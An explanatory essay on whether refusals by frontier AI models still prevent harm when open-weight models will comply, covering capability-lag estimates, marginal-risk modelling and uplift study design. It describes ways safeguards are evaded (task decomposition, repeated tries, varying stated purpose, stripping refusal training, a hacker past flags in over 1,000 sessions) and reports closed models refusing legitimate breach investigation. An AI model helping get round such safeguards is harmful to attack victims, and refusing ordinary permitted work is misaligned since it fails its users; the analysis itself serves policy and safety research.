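# Do refusals by the strongest AI models matter when weaker open-weight models will comply?

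## What is the disagreement about?

Companies that build the most capable AI models train them to refuse requests that could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. Other companies publish models that anyone can download and run on their own machines, where nobody enforces such limits. These models are weaker but only months behind, and someone refused by the best model can try one of them instead. Researchers, governments and the companies themselves disagree about how much harm the refusals of the strongest models still prevent.

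A large language model is a program that produces text and computer code in response to written requests. Its abilities depend on its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date. It is usually a *closed model*, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and customers can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their Claude and GPT models this way. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Llama, from the American company Meta, and Kimi, GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek, from Chinese companies. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, but using a model requires only the weights and enough computing power.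 The *capability lag* is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

### Which safeguards survive a release

A *refusal* occurs when a model, or a filter around it, declines a request as dangerous. *Safeguards* include refusals, monitoring, account bans and limits on who gets access.

Developers produce refusals in two ways. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and this tendency is stored in its weights. Developers also run filters alongside the model. A filter is usually a classifier, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as a small automated AI system that detects a potentially harmful request or output and blocks the response. Because every request passes through the developer's service, the developer can also look for patterns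 of misuse across many conversations and close the accounts responsible.

*Gated access* means offering a model's most dangerous abilities only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI likewise allows unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models only by vetted researchers and by government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Developers combine these measures because any one of them can fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this "defence-in-depth".

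Nearly all safeguards against misuse depend on controlling access to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists four abilities that a developer permanently loses by publishing weights: detecting and disrupting misuse, repairing safeguards as weaknesses emerge, controlling who uses the model, and withdrawing it. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still add filters and bans, but these don't apply to anyone who runs a separate copy. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but people who download the model can remove it cheaply. Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data, which some campaigners recommend, might hold up better because the model would never have learned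 it.

### Two positions

One camp holds that safeguards on the strongest model still keep the hardest steps of an attack out of reach, which gives defenders time to prepare. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between the best closed models and open-weight models on cyber skills. It treats that lag as "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

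Anthropic had already acted on this reasoning in April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the company decided against a general release. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic instead gave the model to firms such as Microsoft, Google and Cisco, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that such abilities would spread before long, so it was trying to give these organisations a head start, not to keep the capability out of the world for good. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not one of the trusted partners, called giving them extra time "a reasonable trade-off".

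Denial is the other half of the case, and it depends on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with everything else available. If only the frontier model can perform some step, an attacker whom it refuses has no equally good alternative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a related worry in a July 2026 statement of the company's position on open weights. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he also asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. His example was biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly while the defence takes years. If he is right, a delay of a few months does little for the defenders, and refusals in biology need to deny the step itself to be worthwhile.

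The opposing camp thinks that denying bad actors help from the strongest models is largely symbolic. It had a chance to make this case in June 2026. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the US Commerce Department shut off worldwide access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June over concerns about cyber risk, and the Chinese company Zhipu released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day. Two weeks later, Tom Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published on the website Lawfare, that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

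Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argues that open-weight models are now close to the strongest models. He cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The evaluators found it competitive with both on structured cybersecurity tasks, though weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. He also cites a case that the security firm OALABS Research reconstructed from an attacker's own files, in which a single hacker of modest skill used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. Uren thinks the hacker could now get the same results with Qwen 3.6 running on his own hardware.

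The closed models' safeguards had barely slowed him down. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past all of those flags. Uren argues that this is because legitimate security testing and criminal hacking look alike unless one knows what the user intends. Closed models can also refuse legitimate work. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* mentions that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, turned to Chinese open-weight models to investigate a break-in after closed ones had refused. Uren concludes that governments should plan for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their own computer, and should focus on hardening computer systems instead of mandating stronger guardrails.

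The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that restricting models may take political attention and money away from repairing weak infrastructure. Lambert went further in the autumn and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos leaked as an open-weight model in April. He cited GLM-5.3, which he judged to have reached the same level and which had caused little publicly visible change since its release more than a month earlier. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he stood by most of the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

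Uren's case is strongest for what he calls "workaday hacking" and weaker for the most advanced attacks. He grants that attackers cannot simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, and he concedes that Kimi is weak at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. His remark about Qwen 3.6 is a judgement unsupported by testing. The hacker he describes used closed models that were at or near the frontier when they came out, so that example is better evidence that safeguards fail than that open-weight models have made them irrelevant.

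### Three claims that people run together

Much of the argument goes wrong because "open models will do it anyway" can mean that open-weight models comply with dangerous requests, that they are capable enough to help, or that a dangerous project would go ahead without the strongest model. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

The least contested point is that open-weight models will comply. AISI reports that safeguards largely failed to impede its tests of recent open-weight models, and Anthropic assumes the same in its complaint about open weights. But a model can comply and still write an exploit that does not run, so a compliance score doesn't measure whether the help was any good.

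A model can be more capable at some tasks than at others. An open-weight model may match last winter's strongest models on most of a test suite but fall short on the one part that an attacker cannot do alone. That part is a *limiting step*, the step most likely to make the whole project fail, and an average score can hide the model's weakness on it.

Whether the project fails without the strongest model depends on the person as well as the models. A skilled attacker may not need a model for a step that would stop a beginner. After a refusal, people can turn to another model, an ordinary tool or a human expert, which is called *substitution*. They can also split a task into parts and give the parts to different models or people, which is called *task decomposition*. Some obstacles can remain whichever model is used. Lambert gives the example of researchers at Epoch AI who used GLM-5.3 to build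 a working attack on the Firefox browser. Finding the flaw is only one of several stages, and a criminal with the same exploit would still have to bring victims to it.

For weaker open-weight models to make a refusal pointless, they must comply, they must be able enough for the step in question, and it must be false that the project fails without the strongest model. If any of these conditions does not hold, the refusal may still be preventing something. (A refusal can also be pointless because a textbook would have served just as well, but then open-weight models are not the reason.)

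The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both accept that open-weight models will comply with requests the strongest models refuse, and that the open-weight models are weaker. They disagree about whether serious attacks depend on the abilities that open-weight models still lack, and about how much a head start of a few months is worth.

### Refusals also fail on the strongest models

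The strong closed models in this dispute refuse some harmful requests but not all. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises AISI's first report on frontier AI trends, notes that safeguards had improved but that protection still varied substantially by developer and by kind of misuse.

A pilot test from July 2026 illustrates the variation. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, graded almost 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. The requests came from real terrorist use cases. Each was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the testers varied the purpose that the supposed user gave. They then compared the answers with what a web search would turn up. This comparison measures a form of *uplift*, which generally means how much better a person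 does at a task with a given model than without it, but the testers graded only the text of the responses and nobody attempted the tasks.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that around a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a search easily finds. Another 57 percent were full refusals, and in 15 percent the model opened with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway. Models complied with the same technical request 17 percent of the time under one stated purpose and 42 percent under another, which supports Uren's point that safeguards depend on an intention nobody can verify. They also refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. Two open-weight models with their safety training removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

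The headline figure of one third is an average over a mixed group of models, most of them open-weight and some of them small, so it does not show how often the strongest closed models fail. Claude ranked among the safest, alongside Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Tech Against Terrorism concluded that open versus closed "was not the dividing line". The group regards its figures as a minimum because it asked single questions and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list. It also wants governments and developers to fund benchmarks of this sort, which gives it a possible stake in the results, so independent replication would be useful.

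A second edition in October ranked 134 models on 627 requests. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 gave a complete answer, 51 more gave useful advice, and two provisionally passed. Both of those were Anthropic's, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. One complete answer on a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail a model, which makes these results sound worse than the pilot's. Most requests got no usable answer, with the rate of usable answers running from just under 2 percent to 16.9 percent depending on the purpose the user stated. The group cautions, CBS News reports, that its scores measure only whether a model supplied the requested material. It did not test whether anyone could have used that material. The results are good evidence about compliance, but they leave open whether any attack would have failed without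 the answer.

How much a safeguard failure matters depends on what other available models can do. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic responded with a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic (2026) nonetheless described the original failure as minor. It had given the same work to other models, and several, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic was testing its own product, but its reasoning is sound and applies equally to refusals that work. If Kimi K2.7 can do the job, blocking Fable 5 does not prevent an attacker from getting the same result.

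## How can one tell whether a step depends on the strongest model?

Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other models covered a single task, but a harmful project has many steps. To find out what a refusal prevents, one has to ask how much worse the attacker would do at each step without the strongest model.

### Marginal risk and its critics

The method comes from a dispute over whether companies should publish model weights. Several studies had warned that open models could help people make pathogens, write phishing emails or spread disinformation. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that such warnings mean little unless we know what the same people could do without those models. It proposes measuring marginal risk, which is the risk open models add compared with a stated reference point, such as closed models or older technology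 like web search.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six parts. An analyst identifies the threat, including the attacker and their resources. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, gathers evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. They wrote that these six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though the gaps did not make the studies wrong.

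Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, where attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Their judgment about vulnerabilities dates from early 2024 and concerns models far weaker than today's, so only the method is still useful.

Kapoor and colleagues mostly took a world without open models as their baseline and asked what publishing the weights would add. For refusals, the baseline already includes open-weight models, and the question is what unrestricted access to the frontier model would add.

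Developers soon adopted the idea. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft's framework compared a new model with the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Under Meta's framework, a model was a critical risk only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model".

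Their baselines differ, though. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models as baselines. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

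The main criticism is that small increases in risk add up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If each new release is compared only with existing models, it can look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem.

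The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds a moral objection. It argues that if a careless laboratory has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, its conduct doesn't become acceptable when a second, equally careless laboratory opens. A commenter replied with an example in which the marginal risk is small even though the total is very high. Each developer has an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligent system, and there is a 90 percent chance that the first one built kills everyone. With two developers, the risk of catastrophe is 86.4 percent, and a third adds less than 3 percentage points.

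These are good objections to using marginal risk as an excuse, but they don't show that it is the wrong measure of what a refusal prevents, which is a question about cause and effect. They are a reason to report both marginal and total risk, as the example below does.

Evidence that could answer this question is still scarce. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) criticizes most evaluations for not systematically comparing models with existing tools and closed models.

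### A project as a chain of steps

Suppose that a harmful project consists of several steps and that all of them must succeed. At each step the attacker uses whichever gives the best chance: their own skill with ordinary tools, an open-weight model, or the frontier model. If the frontier model refuses, the attacker falls back on the better of the other two. Multiplying the chances at all the steps gives the chance that the whole project succeeds, so:

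*effect of refusals = (product of the best chances with the frontier model) − (product of the best chances without it)*

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of this kind for nine types of cyberattack. It compares a scenario where AI gives attackers no real help with one where they can fully use a model's dangerous abilities. The second scenario does not distinguish between attackers who bypassed a closed model's safeguards and those who altered an open-weight model. That is reasonable for estimating what AI adds in total, but estimating the effect of refusals requires separating the two kinds of model.

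The following numbers are invented and describe no real project.

| Step | Own skill | With an open-weight model | With the frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Design | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Assembly | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Delivery | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the frontier model's help, the attacker's chance of success is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 9.1 percent. If the frontier model refuses everything, the chance is 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 2.7 percent. Refusals cut the attacker's chance by about 6.5 percentage points, a relative reduction of 71 percent.

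With no model, the attacker would succeed 0.9 percent of the time. The frontier model raises that chance tenfold, but refusals can't prevent all of this uplift, because the attacker can still use the open-weight model, which triples the unaided chance. A study that compared the frontier model only with no model might lead a reader to conclude that refusals prevent the whole tenfold uplift.

Nearly all of the effect comes from design, where using the frontier model instead of the open-weight model triples the chance of success. Refusing to help with research has no effect, because the open-weight model helps with it equally well. A step can be very hard without depending on the strongest model. Delivery, for example, is a limiting step that no model can help with. It makes the project five times less likely to succeed with or without refusals, so the 71 percent stays the same, but refusals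 prevent fewer attacks in absolute terms.

Dependence is also a matter of degree. Access to the frontier model in this example more than triples the attacker's chance of success, but the model would not be a critical risk on a literal reading of Meta's definition, because the attack sometimes succeeds without it.

Small changes to the example alter the result a good deal. Suppose first that each attacker gets one try at the safeguards, and that 30 percent get through and receive the frontier model's full help. The cut then falls from 71 to about 50 percent. With ten independent tries each, 97 percent of attackers would get through and the refusals would achieve almost nothing. This is a reason to close accounts after repeated violations, since a ban limits the number of tries.

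Now suppose the safeguards hold but the open-weight model improves, giving an attacker who uses it a 0.55 chance of succeeding at design. Refusals then cut the attacker's overall chance of success by only 20 percent. An attacker who meets a refusal now succeeds 7.3 percent of the time instead of 2.7 percent, so refusals matter less because the world has become more dangerous. The critics' point about baselines is that people who look only at the shrinking benefit of refusals would miss this increase in danger.

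The frontier model may also refuse the wrong step. If design looks like ordinary engineering, the model may answer design questions and refuse only the more alarming questions about assembly. The attacker then keeps the frontier model's 0.6 at design and falls back to 0.7 at assembly, and the cut is 12.5 percent. An evaluation that counted refusals of alarming requests would give this model a perfect score. Attackers can deliberately get the same result by splitting a task into harmless-looking parts.

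### Why retries matter

The example gives the attacker one attempt at each step, but many steps allow more. If each attempt has a 0.2 chance of success and the attacker can see at once whether it worked, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent.

Ten attempts at design, if the attacker can see which ones work, would raise the open-weight user's chance at that step from 0.2 to 0.89 and the frontier user's from 0.6 to almost 1. The whole project would then succeed 11.9 percent of the time with refusals and 15.2 percent without them. With the same two models, refusals would cut the attacker's chance of success by 22 percent instead of 71, because repeated attempts make up for much of the weaker model's disadvantage.

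Retrying with a weaker model works only if each attempt takes little time and material and failures are easy to see. A program that crashes has failed visibly, and another attempt may take a few minutes. If a fault shows only when someone uses the finished product, the attacker has to repeat the whole project to try again. Refusals by the strongest models should therefore be a stronger barrier at steps where each attempt uses up scarce materials or weeks of work than at steps where the attacker can test the result quickly, as with much computer code.

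The figure of 89 percent also holds only if the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. A chance of 0.2 might mean that one person in five can do the step and the other four never will. In that case, ten attempts by the same person are no better than one. An attempt can also expose the attacker. If each failure carried a 10 percent risk of arrest, the chance of success within ten attempts would fall from 89 to 69 percent.

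### Where the model goes wrong

Multiplying the chances is correct as long as each one is the chance of success given that the earlier steps have worked. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected ratings in this form in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They asked experts to rate each stage of written attack plans as if all the earlier stages had succeeded, however badly the plan had handled them.

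Averages over many people can still mislead. Suppose half of a group can do both steps of a task and the other half can do neither. Each step has an average success rate of 50 percent, and multiplying the two gives 25 percent, but half the group would succeed. Doing a step once can also make it easier later. Murray and colleagues give the example of an intruder who has found a way to move between computers in a network and can reuse it.

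Refusals achieve less when the attacker has another way to complete a step. Murray and colleagues model some steps as requiring several techniques together and others as requiring any one of several. In some cases the attacker can try all the alternatives, and in others the attacker must commit to one. If the attacker in the invented example could hire someone with a 0.4 chance of completing the design, refusals would cut the chance of success by 42 percent, rather than the 71 percent found when that option is left out.

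The result also depends on who the attacker is. An expert who has a 0.6 chance of doing the design alone loses only the frontier model's help with assembly, and the cut is 12.5 percent. Gupta and colleagues excluded both experts and complete beginners from most of their study, reasoning that experts could already do much of the work and that beginners could not act on guidance. Refusals should make the most difference to people in between, who know enough to use the help but not enough to do without it.

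Attackers may also fail to use their best option. Some won't know that a capable open-weight model exists, and others will find it hard to run. Williams and colleagues doubt that one can assume attackers know about these models and can easily switch to them. When attackers give up after a refusal or choose a poor substitute, refusals prevent more harm than predicted by a model in which the attacker picks the single best tool. That model also leaves out a possibility Williams and colleagues point out, that two AI models used together may do more harm than either alone.

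The chance that one attack succeeds is only part of the risk. Murray and colleagues multiply it by the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year and the damage per success. They estimated that changes in all four quantities contribute to AI's effect on risk, and that none dominates. A frontier model that made attacks faster, but no more likely to succeed, would still add to the harm, and a test of success rates alone would not detect the increase.

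### The experiment that would measure it

A randomised experiment with three groups could measure the chances of success at a single step. Researchers would recruit people with the same skills as the attackers of concern and give everyone correct results from the earlier steps, so that people who would have failed at research could still be tested on design. One group would have the internet but no AI model, the second would also have the best open-weight model with its refusal training removed, as a determined attacker would use it, and the third would have the frontier model without safeguards.

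The gap between the no-model group and the open-weight group would show how much people can already gain from models that nobody can withdraw. The gap between the open-weight group and the frontier group would show the most help that refusals could remove at that step. A fourth group, using the frontier model with its safeguards on, would show how much of that help the safeguards remove in practice.

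Participants should have to complete the step, or a harmless equivalent, because a convincing written answer may not work in practice. This is seldom possible for the most dangerous steps. The plans that Gupta and colleagues studied were never carried out, so the experts' estimates of whether they would succeed are forecasts.

The size of such an experiment depends on the gap it has to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 0.2 and 0.6 at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need a little over 20 people per group, while the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 would require nearly 300. Small trials can therefore find the steps where the frontier model makes a very large difference, but a small trial that finds no difference is weak evidence that refusals have no effect. The results would also go out of date, because the open-weight group would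 need a new model every few months.

No published study of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons appears to have had all three groups. Gupta and colleagues compared eleven studies from 2023 to 2026, including their own, and their table shows none with a separate group for an open-weight model. The closest in design is a trial Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 experts and three groups. It used two versions of Claude 3, the ordinary one and one trained only to be helpful, so it gives evidence about the effect of safety training but not about what people could do with a substitute.

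Gupta and colleagues also had three groups, with 527 participants or teams in total. One group planned an attack without a model, another used a model from the start, and the third planned without the model and then used it to revise the plan. Both groups that used a model had the same one.

Other trials have compared people who had models with people who had none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which one group had models and the internet and the other had only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants with AI access could choose among Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4 and many others. Because this design measures the benefit of a collection of models, it cannot show how much of that benefit would remain if the strongest ones refused.

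The table in Gupta and colleagues leaves out cyberattacks, so a study with all three groups may exist for them. Murray and colleagues instead asked nine cybersecurity experts to judge how the chances in one type of attack would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. The experts' estimates varied more as the tasks got harder, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. One would also expect the frontier model's advantage over open-weight models to be largest on hard tasks, so expert judgement is least reliable at the steps where refusals might matter most.

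## How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight models and the frontier in months. Estimates made in 2026 range from about two months to ten. Much of that spread comes from which tests researchers choose and how they calculate the lag.

### Turning scores into months

An open-weight model's lag is usually measured as the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this using the Intelligence Index, in which the research firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one number. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60.

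Another way to measure the lag is to start from a closed model and count the months until an open-weight model matches it. In June, that lag was still unknown for Fable 5, because no open-weight model had matched it. Looking forward and looking back give the same lag only while both kinds of model improve at the same steady pace. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in March, a new one scores 80 in April, and an open-weight model reaches 50 in July. Looking back from July, the lag is four months. If open-weight models then gain 5 points a month, they reach 80 the following January, so the lag looking forward from April is nine months.

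To estimate how long refusals on a new model will keep an ability scarce, a developer needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match that ability. Nearly all published estimates instead measure how long open-weight models took to match earlier models.

The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. An earlier estimate by the group was three months. The average gap in score in 2026 was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. The lag is measured from when any closed model first reached the open-weight model's score, while the 8-point gap is measured against the best closed model. A four-month lag can therefore coincide with a gap that took OpenAI eight months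 to cover.

Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment used a method that does not need a combined index. He set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 passed in January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. The method works only if the models that reached each threshold first were tested on the benchmark. It also leaves out thresholds that no open-weight model has passed, so it too measures only past lags.

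Tveit Ihle found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Anyone can read the questions in a public test, and he suspects that Chinese labs are training their models to do well on them, perhaps unintentionally. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a larger discrepancy for DeepSeek V4. The developer's own results put the model about two months behind the frontier, but CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, put it about eight months behind.

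The age of a test also matters. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring the whole history of the lag with one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark was made in a particular era. Once all the leading models score near 100 percent on a test, it can no longer show a difference between them.

The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured from when models are finished or when they are released. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Measuring from public release therefore makes Chinese developers look closer to the frontier than they are. Public release is still the right starting point for assessing misuse, because outsiders can't misuse a model before they have access to it.

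### What the British and American governments measured

AISI's July 2026 study of cyber skills is the most detailed public measurement of how far open-weight models lag in a dangerous field. AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering, attacking websites and cryptography. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person without security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Models had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

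GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. There were only eight expert tasks, so the result at that level is weak evidence. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads the same chart as placing V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. On that reading, V4-Pro's lag could be as long as eight months.

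AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack without help. Its simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even at release.

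Combining these results, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months. In earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of six to ten months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. When a model stalls on a network, AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. However, AISI did not try to tune the open-weight models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

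CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests of cyber skills and reached nearly the same answer. It found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber skills, a lag of about four months, and similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters for these comparisons because refusals would have lowered their scores and made the lag look shorter.

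To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI uses a method from human exam scoring called item response theory. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))*

CAISI chooses the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the benchmark results. Its estimates of overall ability use results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. In its charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better would solve it 91 percent of the time. But a single ability score, like any average, can hide a weakness at a step that limits the whole task.

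The separate scores, in percent, show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
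| Difficult hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits for known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as Mythos Preview on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, although its results on the science questions alone would suggest that it had caught up.

The newest estimate is for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI published the estimate in October, when GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model on the index. AISI and CAISI found a lag of four months for GLM-5.2, but the difference may reflect different tests as much as a widening lag.

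### The lag depends on the task

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind on cyber skills than in general, while CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest the reverse. These categories may be too broad for the comparison to tell us much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

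Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports larger differences between individual tasks. It compares Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, with four of Anthropic's own models. In some tests, the models used photographs or a week of a person's social media posts to work out where the person was. In others, they wrote flight software for a simulated drone and improved it after a limited number of test flights.

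| Result | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph, median error | 385 km | 384 km | 181 km | 47 km | 37 km |
| Photographs placed within 1 km | 16.7% | 9.9% | 18.0% | 23.1% | 23.7% |
| Locating a person's home from posts, median error | 26 km | 31 km | 22 km | 21 km | 20 km |
| Drone hits a parked, conspicuous vehicle | 15% | 5% | 80% | 53% | 70% |
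| Drone hits a vehicle moving at road speed | 1.6% | 0% | 47% | 17% | 20% |

Kimi K3 was nearly as good as the best Claude models at locating people from their posts, and the older GLM-5.2 matched Sonnet 5, so a user would lose little if a frontier model refused that request. They would lose much more if it refused to write the guidance software, because Opus 5's version hit the moving vehicle about 30 times as often as Kimi K3's.

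Even within one kind of task, the gap depends on the conditions. In a test of dropping a payload within five metres of a target, Kimi K3 succeeded on 83 percent of flights when the target stood still. When the target moved slowly, Kimi K3 succeeded on 53 percent of flights and Opus 5 on 76 percent. When the target weaved in gusty wind, Kimi K3 almost never succeeded and Opus 5 succeeded on 28 percent. Kimi K3 could fly a route with a clean satellite signal, but missed its destination by more than 100 metres when the signal was jammed or falsified.

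Anthropic sells the closed models in this comparison. It tested only software in simulation and did not measure how much the models would help a person. The models worked without a human partner, and Anthropic thinks a partner could correct many of the mistakes that held the weaker models back. The difference could therefore be smaller for a competent engineer than it looks in the table.

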